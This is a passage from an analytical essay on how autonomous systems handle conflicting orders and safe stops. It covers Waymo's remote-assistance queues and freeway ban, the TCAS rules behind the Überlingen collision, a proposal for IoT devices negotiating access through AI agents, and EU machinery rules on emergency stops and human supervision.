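Hiring enough agents for the worst hour would be wasteful. In the last row of the table, Waymo would need 400 agents to keep up, and most of them would have nothing to do the next day. Reducing the number of questions makes more sense. Waymo has begun sending its cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Agents could also answer for several cars at once. When one agent confirms that the signals at a junction are out, the system could pass the answer to every car that arrives in the next ten minutes.

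Each request also needs a time limit. Waymo's cars wait until agents have dealt with their requests, according to the company's filing. Waymo says in its letter that a car that loses contact with the agents can drive on and find a place to pull over. But a car in a queue for an agent is still connected, so that option doesn't limit its wait. The car should act on its own after perhaps 20 seconds, much as the insulin pump returns to its preset rate when an order lapses. It could cross if its sensors show a clear junction, or turn off the road and park if they don't. Aurora applies a similar rule to its trucks, which must remain safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

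The car should also ask before it enters the junction, while it still has somewhere to go. This is harder when other robotaxis are in the way. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stalled cars were blocking one another, so someone might have had to free them in a particular order. An agent who sees one car's question at a time cannot work out that order, so the company needs a dispatcher with a map of all its stopped cars.

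Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, called the episode an "operational management failure" and said that the cars' software did not appear to be at fault, according to Fortune (2025). But operations and software overlap here, because the software made the cars wait for an answer. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman says that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations. A useful test would simulate a blackout across a whole district, with every car requesting help at once, and then cut the mobile network.

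### A closed work zone and a police traffic break

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across every lane to hold back the cars behind it, usually so crews can clear debris or a crash ahead. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage in which an officer swerves in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

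California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, saying they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that Waymo then stopped offering freeway rides in its other markets too. The company stressed that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

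The DMV had reason to act before anyone was hurt, because Waymo had already tried to fix the same fault. After similar incidents in the spring, the company paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. Its report to the federal regulator described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones, according to Potter. Freeway service returned in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026), and the new incidents followed four months later. A passenger in one of the May incidents told CBS News that the car sped up among the construction signs while police chased it (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

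Waymo issued another recall on 20 November, covering closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. The recall will be a software update, so the cars will stay in service. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan says these cases are all difficult because police and road crews suspend the normal rules and expect drivers to understand. He also asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer.

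### Telling an officer from a prankster

At a junction, authentication means working out whether the person waving is entitled to direct traffic. A uniform, a reflective vest and a patrol car with flashing lights are all evidence, though a vest is weaker evidence because anyone can buy one. The person is also more likely to be genuine if the traffic signals are out, especially if human drivers are following the person's directions.

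A car can stop for almost anyone who orders it to, but it needs good evidence that an order to go is genuine. Some invented numbers show how this follows from the harm-and-benefit threshold in the first section. If stopping for a prankster has a harm of 1 and stopping for a real officer has a benefit of 19, the car should stop when there is more than a 5% chance that the order is genuine. If driving through a red light for a prankster has a harm of 95 and doing so for an officer has a benefit of 5, the car should go only when that chance is above 95%.

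The car can lower the second threshold by continuing to watch for crossing traffic while it follows the order. If this cuts the harm from 95 to 5, the threshold falls to 50%. The car should therefore obey an officer who waves it through a red light, but keep its collision avoidance on.

| Order | What a prankster could cause | What the car should require |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or slow down | A delay, or a trapped passenger | A clear gesture, followed by a check if the car has to stay |
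| Go through a red light | A collision | Signs of authority and a clear junction |
| Keep out of a district | Stranded passengers | A message through a registered channel |
| Let somebody drive the car away | Theft or kidnapping | Confirmation by the company's staff |

A robber or harasser could trap a passenger in a car that stops for anyone. The car should then connect the passenger to an agent, who can look at the scene and tell the car to leave when the way is clear. A bystander who waves the car away from a fallen power line also has no authority over it, but the car should treat the warning as information and slow down.

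Hogan also asks what happens if the car loses sight of the officer. An order to go should lapse within seconds, since the officer may have changed it, but an order to stop should last until the car sees a new signal or an agent has checked the scene. If an officer's detour leads onto a freeway that the car isn't allowed to use, the car has two valid but conflicting instructions. California's rules for heavy trucks suggest an answer. If a detour conflicts with limits on the truck's size or weight, the company must make sure the truck can park legally while someone checks whether it can take the route. Aviation has had to settle a similar conflict between air traffic controllers and automatic collision warnings.

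Human agents cannot make all of these decisions. At 65 mph, a car travels about 870 metres in 30 seconds, so it has to recognise a traffic break by itself. A traffic break should be among the easier orders to handle safely, since slowing down behind a patrol car with flashing lights does little harm even when it isn't necessary.

Police could also confirm some orders electronically. If a department plans to direct traffic by hand after a fireworks display, it could send operators a digitally signed message with the location and an end time. The cars' software could then accept weaker visual evidence that a person in the junction is directing traffic. This would not work for an officer who has just come across a crash.

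### What California requires in an emergency

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the duties towards emergency officials, which began on 1 July. For driverless vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), a company must certify that:

- its staff answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds whenever a vehicle is on a public road
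- an official standing near the vehicle can reach staff within 30 seconds through a two-way voice device
- staff who know the vehicle's situation can immobilise it, let the official move it, or have it move as the official directs
- the company tells its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's electronic message, known as emergency geofencing

If a vehicle has an override system, police and firefighters must be able to use it to stop or move the vehicle, and the company must train them.

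The 30-second limit addresses the calls that went unanswered in the blackout. It also gives officials a better way to prove who they are than a hand signal, because an agent can look at the scene and ask questions. The rule on the voice device does not specify how the agent should verify the answers. Companies must separately certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands", a requirement that covers hacking better than it covers someone impersonating an officer in person.

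Emergency geofencing avoids most of this uncertainty, since the company knows in advance who may send the messages. A false message would also do limited damage, because it can only keep cars out of an area. The company must send its instruction to the cars within two minutes, but they may take longer to leave. A car that is stuck in gridlock or waiting for an agent to answer it cannot leave right away. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department applied the time limit to the instruction after commenters objected that an earlier draft went beyond the state's law.

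Three days after the emergency duties began, Waymo cars were caught in gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. One weakness of the rules is that a company has 30 business days to set up geofencing after an official asks for it, so an official who asked on 1 July might have had to wait until mid-August.

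Police can now also send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The same rules let the DMV restrict a permit instead of suspending it, for example by excluding certain types of road. The freeway ban is such a restriction, so Waymo can still drive on the other roads its permit covers. The DMV must lift the ban once it is satisfied that Waymo has corrected the faults.

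Parts of the rules may not survive a legal challenge. Inside Global Tech notes that requiring the voice device regulates vehicle design, which federal law may reserve for the national regulator. Federal standards would avoid that problem and apply in every state. In *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, Pho (2026) reports a proposal for standards that would keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

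### When pulling over is the wrong response

California asks companies to describe how a car will come to a controlled stop after a failure and, as far as practicable, move a safe distance from the traffic lanes. Moving out of the lanes would have kept junctions clear in the blackout. In October 2023 the same kind of manoeuvre badly injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human-driven car struck her and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then began a programmed pull-over with her underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), according to Occupy SF's *‘Stuck and Confused’ Waymo Robotaxis Snarl San Francisco Traffic During Massive Blackout*. Regulators withdrew Cruise's permit, and the company eventually closed its robotaxi service.

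The pull-over was disastrous because the software had misjudged what the car had hit, though it would have been reasonable after a minor knock to the side. Choosing a safe state after a collision therefore requires knowing where people are. If the car cannot account for someone it was tracking just before the impact, it should stay where it is, warn other drivers and call for help.

According to Waymo's letter, its cars alert staff within about 100 milliseconds of a collision and are designed to pull over with or without a person's confirmation. Pulling over on a freeway protects passengers from a second crash, and waiting for an answer could be fatal if the agents were as busy as they were in the blackout. But pulling over would repeat Cruise's error if the sensors missed a person under the car. The car should therefore pull over on its own only when it has positive evidence that the space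 under and around it is clear. Otherwise, it should wait for an agent to confirm.

### What the crash record measures

Waymo's strongest defence is that its cars crash less than people do. Waymo wrote in its letter that, over their first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Potter reports that Waymo later claimed reductions of 95% for serious crashes and 82% for crashes with any injury. Waymo produced all these figures and chose the human benchmark, but the gap is too large for moderate errors to close. If the true human rate were half the benchmark, the 90% reduction would still be 80%.

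The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as it put more cars on the road. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes in California this year up to 19 November. That share is a poor measure of safety, because Waymo runs most of the state's robotaxis and the count includes crashes that other drivers caused.

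The crash record does not resolve the DMV's complaint. Waymo opened its freeway service only in November 2025, so public freeway rides can account for at most a small part of the 127 million miles. The crash rate excludes cars that drive through a closed work zone without hitting anyone or that hold up an ambulance. An average over millions of ordinary miles is also a poor predictor of a rare event that stops hundreds of cars at once.

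The safety record comes mostly from city streets and is a good reason to keep the cars there. If the state banned them there too, some passengers would travel with human drivers, who on this evidence crash more often. As of 21 November 2026, Waymo was still providing more than half a million trips a week on city streets. It was testing on freeways only with specialists behind the wheel, and the DMV had set no date for lifting the ban. The June recall did not prevent the November incidents, so a new software update alone is weak evidence that the problem is fixed. Waymo should have to show that its cars recognise closures and police signals they have not met before, including at night and when the agents are slow to answer.

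## Aircraft collision avoidance and rules for devices with different owners

Two airliners on a collision course can't stop while someone sorts out conflicting instructions, as a robotaxi usually can, and their owners may never have dealt with each other. Since the early 1990s, airliners have therefore carried the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which advises one crew to climb and the other to descend. If a controller on the ground orders the opposite, the crews should follow TCAS. Not every airline taught this in 2002, when two aircraft collided over the German town of Überlingen after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed a controller, killing 71 people.

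### How two units agree on a direction

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes the system in *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011). Each unit sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which also answer air traffic control radar. The unit uses the replies to determine each aircraft's distance and usually its altitude. TCAS therefore works without help from the ground, but it gives no protection against an aircraft whose transponder is missing or broken.

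The unit measures danger mainly in time, by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by the speed at which the gap is closing:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

Two jets that are 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots will meet in 40 seconds. If one is catching up with the other at 60 knots, they have ten minutes. A similar calculation gives the time until they reach the same altitude. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, when both times fall below 48 seconds, the unit issues a traffic advisory, which warns the crew to look for the other aircraft. When both fall below 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". The unit also uses fixed minimum distances to detect aircraft that are already close but converging slowly.

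The unit chooses a direction by modeling a climb and a descent and comparing how far apart each would leave the aircraft. It avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation otherwise. It then sends a message every second that restricts the other unit to the opposite direction. One unit usually detects the threat slightly earlier, so the other receives this message before making its own choice.

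Occasionally both units detect the threat at the same moment and choose the same direction. The unit with the higher address then reverses its choice. Every transponder that TCAS uses for these messages has a unique 24-bit address. The address is unrelated to how easily the aircraft can climb, but it makes a good tie-breaker because both units already have both addresses and so always agree on which one should reverse.

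### One encounter, second by second

Suppose flights A and B are both at 36,000 feet and heading straight for each other at a closing speed of 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile a second. Their pilots give the response TCAS is designed around, starting to climb or descend five seconds after the advisory and soon reaching 1,500 feet a minute.

| Seconds left | Distance (nautical miles) | What happens | Vertical gap (feet) |
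|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 12 | Both units announce "traffic, traffic", and the crews look outside | 0 |
| 35 | 8.75 | A's unit selects a climb and restricts B's unit to a descent | 0 |
| 34 | 8.5 | B's unit selects a descent | 0 |
| 30 | 7.5 | A starts to climb, and B starts to descend a second later | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | Both aircraft are moving at 1,500 feet a minute | 400 |
| 16 | 4 | Both units announce "level off, level off" | 600 |
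| 0 | 0 | The aircraft pass, and the units announce "clear of conflict" | More than 600 |

Ignoring an advisory is much safer than manoeuvring against it. If B's crew did nothing, A's climb alone would open a gap of 600 feet about four seconds before the aircraft passed. If B's crew climbed at the same rate as A, the gap would be about 25 feet, so two airliners would collide.

### The collision over Überlingen

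On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board was flying west at 36,000 feet, and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying north at the same altitude. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft while his colleague rested, a practice his employer had tolerated for years, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency.

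The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains how the safeguards on the ground failed. An unexpected arrival at a nearby airport kept the controller moving between two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning and the main telephone system, and the backup line was wrongly programmed. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and called Zurich three times without getting through.

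At 21:34:42 both TCAS units issued traffic alerts. Seven seconds later, the Zurich controller ordered the Tupolev to descend. At 21:34:56 the Tupolev's unit advised a climb and the Boeing's unit advised a descent. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed their unit's advice, so both aircraft were descending. The controller repeated his order, then told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was at their two o'clock, to the right, when it was approaching from the left. At 21:35:32 the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

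The controller had given the Boeing no order, so obeying him would have kept it at 36,000 feet. The four combinations would have turned out as follows:

| Tupolev follows | Boeing follows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The controller, and descends | The controller, and stays level | About 1,100 feet apart |
| TCAS, and climbs | TCAS, and descends | Apart, since TCAS aims for at least 600 feet |
| TCAS, and climbs | The controller, and stays level | Probably apart, because the Tupolev's climb could be enough |
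| The controller, and descends | TCAS, and descends | Collision |

The 1,100 feet in the first row comes from the Tupolev's actual descent. Either authority could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. When the crews follow different authorities, they do not always collide, as the third row shows, but the result depends on luck. The units coordinate with each other, but the controller learns of an advisory only if a pilot reports it. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 13 seconds before the collision, while the controller was at his other screen.

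Both crews were following their own companies' procedures. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The Boeing operator's manual followed FAA guidance, which put TCAS first. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which could lead a pilot to think the controller had priority. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators also found the international rules ambiguous, so national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently.

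### Why the machine outranks the controller

A rule that always put the controller first would also have been consistent, but it would rely on the controller when he was most likely to have made a mistake. TCAS issues a resolution advisory only when the controller has failed, or is about to fail, to keep the aircraft apart. Spoken instructions also take longer than the exchange between TCAS units, which can share their choices within a second or two. The Tupolev's crew did not acknowledge the order to descend until 18 seconds after the controller first gave it, when only 25 seconds remained before the collision.

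In its guidance, the FAA now tells pilots to follow the advisory if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, gives similar guidance, although national procedures still differ. Once a crew has reported an advisory, the controller must not contradict it and is no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others. That responsibility resumes when, for example, the aircraft has returned to its assigned altitude.

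TCAS advisories take precedence over a controller's instructions, but warnings about the ground or a dangerous change in wind take precedence over TCAS. The system advises no manoeuvres below about 1,000 feet. Pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves with the autopilot off. They may refuse an advisory if following it would endanger the flight or if they can clearly see the other aircraft and avoid it, but they then take responsibility for staying clear.

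According to FAA safety studies, TCAS reduces near collisions by more than 90%, even though it causes a few itself. This estimate assumes that pilots respond in the way the system was designed for. The reduction is a strong reason to follow TCAS instructions, because a crew with five seconds to react can rarely tell a bad advisory from a good one.

### How pilots responded, and how the software changed

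Early monitoring showed that some pilots ignored advisories, responded late or moved in the wrong direction. The FAA gives no overall compliance rate, but it reports that pilots disobeyed most initial advisories that told them to reverse direction, such as a "climb" during a descent. Controllers found it disruptive when pilots did follow these advisories.

Engineers responded by changing the software. Since version 7.0, if two aircraft are converging vertically but still well separated in altitude, the unit first advises them to slow their climb or descent, which the pilots were probably about to do anyway. By 2011 the FAA described responses in the wrong direction as rare. Most pilots who still did not respond could see the other aircraft or were approaching parallel runways. Without percentages, we cannot tell how large the improvement was.

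Version 7.1, whose standard dates from June 2008, made two further changes. One replaced the announcement "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". The old announcement meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but some had increased their vertical speed instead.

The other change concerns a vertical chase, in which two aircraft near the same altitude both climb or both descend because one crew is not following its advisory. At Überlingen, the units kept to their original directions and issued advisories for the Boeing to descend faster and the Tupolev to climb faster. Version 7.1 can detect a chase and reverse the advisories, so that the crew following TCAS moves away from the other aircraft. The FAA says this reduces the risk of another such accident. Pilots should still never manoeuvre against an advisory, because the software needs time to detect the chase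 and the complying crew needs time to change direction.

### ACAS X and computed advisories

Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS by hand and added special cases as they discovered problems. For its successor, ACAS X, a computer works out the best advisories in advance. The designers provide a statistical model of how aircraft are likely to move and a penalty for each undesirable event. A collision has a huge penalty, while an unnecessary advisory has a small one. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. For each situation $s$, it finds the advisory $a$ with the lowest expected penalty:

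$$J(s) = \min_a \left[ c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, J(s') \right]$$

$c$ is the immediate penalty for an advisory, $P$ is the probability that situation $s'$ comes next, and $J$ is the total expected penalty from that point on. Giving no advisory is also an option. The unit stores the results in a table and looks up the best advisory during flight.

Suppose an aircraft is climbing quickly towards an altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft, where it will probably level off. Such climbs often cause unnecessary advisories. Suppose also that a collision has a penalty of 10,000 and an advisory has a penalty of 1. If an immediate advisory leaves a collision risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If the unit waits five seconds and the aircraft levels off, there is no penalty. If the aircraft keeps climbing, a late advisory leaves a collision risk of 1 in 500, and the expected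 penalty is 1 + 20 = 21.

If there is a 95% chance that the aircraft will level off, the expected penalty for waiting is 0.05 × 21 = 1.05, so the unit should wait. If the chance is 80%, the expected penalty is 4.2, so the unit should give the advisory at once. These numbers are invented. TCAS handles the same problem with a handwritten rule that delays the advisory by up to five seconds.

Optimisation lets designers change the system by adjusting a penalty and recalculating, without adding another exception. But a large table of numbers makes it harder for a person to find the reason for an advisory, and the advisories are only as good as the model and the penalties. ACAS X units also still need common rules, because they must coordinate with older units.

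### What made the rule workable

TCAS's only task is to keep aircraft apart vertically for less than a minute. An advisory typically requires a deviation of no more than 300 to 500 feet, so following an unnecessary one usually does little harm. Pilots would have much better reasons to question its advisories if TCAS could also change an aircraft's destination.

All the units use the same kinds of message and the same tie-breaker, under a common technical standard. Their logic differs somewhat because regulators have allowed several versions to fly at once. The versions only need to choose compatible directions. Regulators also made the system compulsory for large airliners, so no airline had to persuade the others to install it.

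A long record of tests and real encounters also supports the rule. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours with its displays hidden from the pilots, so engineers could study the advisories before anyone acted on them. The developers also simulated millions of encounters. Since the early 1990s, American and European programmes have collected pilots' and controllers' reports and compared them with radar recordings. Engineers used these comparisons to find the faults that versions 7.0 and 7.1 corrected.

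### Devices that meet without any prior relationship

Most devices with different owners have no such standard or history. In *The Internet of Collaborating Things*, Hanafy, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2026) propose a way for such devices to cooperate anyway. Their main example is a delivery robot that enters an apartment building and needs to use the building's map, lift and door locks.

The building first detects the robot and checks its credentials, including its operator, software and purpose of visit. An AI agent then decides what the robot may do, following policies the building's administrator wrote in advance. For example, a policy may let delivery robots use the lobby cameras but not residents' devices. The building gives the robot digitally signed tokens that allow only the necessary actions, and each device checks the token before obeying. The building cancels the tokens when the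 robot leaves.

In the proposal, the building's owner and the robot's owner each have their own agent. The two agents negotiate as equals, and no central authority controls both the building and the robot. No person takes part during the visit, because the researchers expect such meetings to become too frequent for people to approve each one.

Matter's access lists have no field for an end time. Permissions that end with the visit fill that gap, but cancelling a permission doesn't reverse what the robot has already done. If the robot unlocks a door, breaks down and then loses its token, the door stays unlocked. The building therefore needs its own rule that, when a visit ends, locks the door once the doorway is clear.

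### What the researchers tested

The 2026 proposal reports no experiments. The evidence comes from CollabIoT, an earlier prototype built by a team that included four of the same researchers. In *LLM-Driven Auto Configuration for Transient IoT Device Collaboration*, Shastri, Hanafy and colleagues (2025) used five language models to turn a householder's requests into formal policies. They tested 40 policies, each with a precise and a looser wording. The smallest model initially got 20% of the loosely worded requests for grouping devices wrong, but automatic checks found the errors and the model corrected them. Every model eventually produced all the policies correctly.

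All 40 policies were correct, which is encouraging, but the true error rate could still be about 7%. That would be far too high for a policy that controls a front door. The same language model wrote each policy and checked its meaning, so the check could have missed the model's own misinterpretations.

In another test, a model car represented a delivery robot that needed to use a garage lock and a camera. It received its tokens in about 150 milliseconds, and an unlock command took 43 milliseconds. A small computer stood in for the lock, so these times do not include moving a real bolt. The software also handled 50 visiting devices at once, with an average response time of about 36 milliseconds.

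The tokens expire automatically, which limits the damage if the building fails to detect that a visitor has left. The paper's sample token, for a virtual reality headset, lasts about nine and a half hours. That suits an evening of games, but a delivery robot should get only a few minutes. A device that matches several policies gets the permissions from all of them, so one wrong label can give it far more access than its task requires.

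The tests did not include two owners with conflicting policies or a visitor that lied about its purpose. They also covered a safer design than the 2026 proposal, because in CollabIoT the language model writes the policies in advance and ordinary software issues the tokens. The 2026 proposal involves an AI agent in decisions during the visit, and Hanafy and colleagues acknowledge that existing checks cannot guarantee that such decisions are correct.

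### What could replace aviation's conditions

The proposal lacks all the conditions that made the TCAS rule workable, but each has a possible substitute:

| Aviation | The 2026 proposal | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow task | Almost any use of nearby devices | Standard types of visit, such as a lobby delivery, each with a short list of commands |
| One certified protocol with compatible logic | General-purpose protocols and a separate agent for each owner | A tested standard for each type of visit |
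| A fixed rule for ties | No settled way to resolve policy conflicts | Each owner has the final say over its own devices |
| Decades of recorded encounters | A laboratory prototype | Trials without real authority and shared records of incidents |

Disagreement is less dangerous for a delivery robot than for an aircraft because the robot can stop. If the building's owner and the robot's owner cannot agree on terms, the building's owner can refuse access and the parcel can wait outside. Their AI agents do not need to reach a compromise, which might give the robot permissions that neither owner intended.

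Two robots that meet in a narrow doorway need a quick way to decide which goes first. If both are carrying parcels, the one with the lower address could go first. In a hospital, a robot carrying blood for an operation should go before one carrying laundry, regardless of address. The standard could therefore compare urgency first and use addresses only to break ties. The hospital would have to assign the urgency levels, because each robot's owner would otherwise have a reason to claim the highest.

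These conditions do not justify letting the building's software overrule the people in it. TCAS takes priority over the controller because its units have better information and there is very little time to act. A resident who sees a robot about to hit a child may have information the robot lacks, and stopping it by mistake only delays a delivery. Residents, police officers and firefighters should therefore be able to stop any visiting robot, although riskier orders should require stronger proof of authority, as they do with robotaxis.

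The hidden displays in the Piedmont trial suggest a safe way to collect evidence. The agent could record which permissions it would have granted while a person at the front desk made the decisions, and researchers could examine every disagreement. They would need about 30,000 visits to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, an error that occurs once in 10,000 visits. A building with 20 deliveries a day would take about four years to reach that number, but a hundred such buildings could reach it together in 15 days.

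## European law on stopping and supervising autonomous machines

A delivery robot that cannot agree on terms with a building can wait outside only if its maker has given it a safe way to stop. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require makers of many autonomous machines to provide one. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds duties on security flaws and updates, and its AI Act adds requirements for human oversight. However, the rules on stopping may not cover robots sold for housework, and two-legged robots are hard to stop safely.

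### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The detailed requirements are in Annex III. Section 3.1.1 defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. This covers a warehouse robot, for example, but not driverless cars, which fall under vehicle law.

Section 3.2.4 requires an autonomous machine to have, "where relevant", a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position and state, and only while they can see, directly or indirectly, the areas where it moves and works. Under section 3.3, the machine must perform its safety functions itself even when it acts on the supervisor's order. For example, if a supervisor starts the machine while a worker is in its way, the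 machine must still avoid the worker.

Section 3.2.4 also bars the machine from operating when the supervisory function is inactive. This rule suits a warehouse with a control room, but a strict reading would require a home robot to stop whenever the Wi-Fi failed, even with a resident standing beside it. The words "where relevant" may allow a better design, in which a resident supervises through controls on the robot.

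Section 3.3.3 requires the machine to work in an enclosed zone, to detect nearby people, domestic animals and obstacles, or both. Nobody can fence off a kitchen in use, so a home robot has to rely on detection.

Section 1.2.1 limits what a machine may learn. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. A robot may therefore learn where a family keeps its plates, but it may not raise its own speed limit near people because it has learned that they usually step aside. The control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times.

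If software performs a safety function in a self-changing machine, the regulation also requires the system to keep data on its safety decisions for one year. Makers must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. These records would help to establish whose command or which software version caused an injury, but the regulation reserves them for national authorities that make a reasoned request, so an injured resident would need another legal route.

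Section 1.1.9, on tampering, requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must collect evidence of any change to its software, legitimate or not. Connecting another device must not create a hazard. Remote-controlled machines may respond only to their intended control units, which rules out errors like the one in which DJI's servers treated one customer as the owner of thousands of vacuums.

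### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power:

- Category 0 cuts power to the actuators at once. A conveyor belt can usually stop this way.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. A heavy spindle may need its motor to brake it first.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and keeps the power on. A factory robot arm can hold its position this way while a worker loads the next part.

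The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. A machine that keeps its power could start moving again if its controls are faulty.

The Machinery Regulation has similar rules but does not use these category numbers. Under section 1.2.4.1, the power must be cut at the end of a normal stop. Section 1.2.4.2 allows the power to stay on during an operational stop if the system monitors and maintains the stopped condition. Under section 1.2.4.3, an emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements first. It must work in every operating mode, and releasing the button must not restart the machine.

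### A robot that falls when its power is cut

At the World Robot Conference 2026 in Beijing, a humanoid robot lost its remote connection during a live demonstration and collapsed onto its back. According to a column by Mala Bhargava in Mint, its limbs then jerked as if it were having a seizure, and staff had to pin it down to switch it off. The column does not name the robot or explain the fault, so it is weak evidence about how often such failures happen. Bhargava wants every home robot to have a hardware switch that cuts the power for movement and works without Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot's software.

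That switch would have been right for the robot in Beijing, which was already lying down, but it could be dangerous on a standing robot. If a 70-kilogram robot's joints go limp and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, as much as a 5.6-kilogram weight dropped from ten metres. The floor and the robot's body would absorb much of this energy, but the rest could badly injure a child standing next to the robot.

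| What the robot is doing | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | It falls | It kneels, then goes limp | It stays upright, but a fault could make it move again |
| Lying down and thrashing | It goes limp | It may thrash until the power goes off | It may keep thrashing |
| Carrying a hot pan | It falls with the pan | It can put the pan down first | It keeps holding the pan |
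| Gripping someone's arm | Its grip may loosen, but it may fall on the person | It can let go first, if its software works | Its grip may stay closed |

A category 1 stop is the best default for a standing robot, but it relies on software, and a software fault may be why someone pressed the button. A separate timer can limit that risk. If the robot needs two seconds to kneel, the button could start both the kneeling movement and the timer, and a relay would cut the power after two seconds whatever the robot had done. If a separate tilt sensor showed that the robot was already lying down, the relay would cut the power immediately. If the computer had crashed, the robot could thrash for at most two more seconds and might then fall.

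The robot also needs a stop button that people can reach. Someone whose arm is trapped may not be able to reach a button on the robot's back, so the home should have a second one on the wall or on a wristband. A phone app cannot be the only emergency stop, because under section 1.2.1 a failed wireless connection must not create a hazard.

The regulation fits walking robots poorly. Section 3.3.3 excludes the "travelling function" from the general stop rules, so those rules cover a robot's arms but apparently not its walking. For walking, the section requires that the machine can be slowed, stopped and immobilised safely, but it mostly describes a driver who operates the brakes. It also requires remote-controlled machines to stop immediately if they receive no valid signal within a set time. A robot that stopped its legs mid-stride would fall over, so it has to be able to balance without the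 connection.

Section 1.3.1 requires machines to be stable enough not to fall, and section 1.2.6 requires that a power failure not lead to a hazard. A two-legged robot with a dead battery can hardly meet either requirement in full. Annex III accepts a design that comes as close to an objective as the state of the art permits, but section 1.1.2 requires makers to eliminate hazards through design before they add protective measures. A robot with a broad, heavy wheeled base stays upright without power, so a maker that chooses legs should have a good reason, such as a need to climb stairs.

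A standard could settle how a robot that must balance actively to stay upright should stop. The international standards body ISO has been drafting one for industrial mobile robots of this kind, ISO 25785-1, but it was still unfinished in 2025. Even when finished, it would be written for workplaces, where employers can train people and keep children out.

### Security updates and human oversight

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most products that connect to a network or another device, although cars and medical devices such as insulin pumps have separate rules. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report later. From 11 December 2027, they must also ensure that products have no known exploitable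 vulnerabilities when sold, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. DJI said it had no evidence that anyone had misused the flaw in its vacuums, so it might not have had to report a similar flaw under this rule, though it would still have had to fix it.

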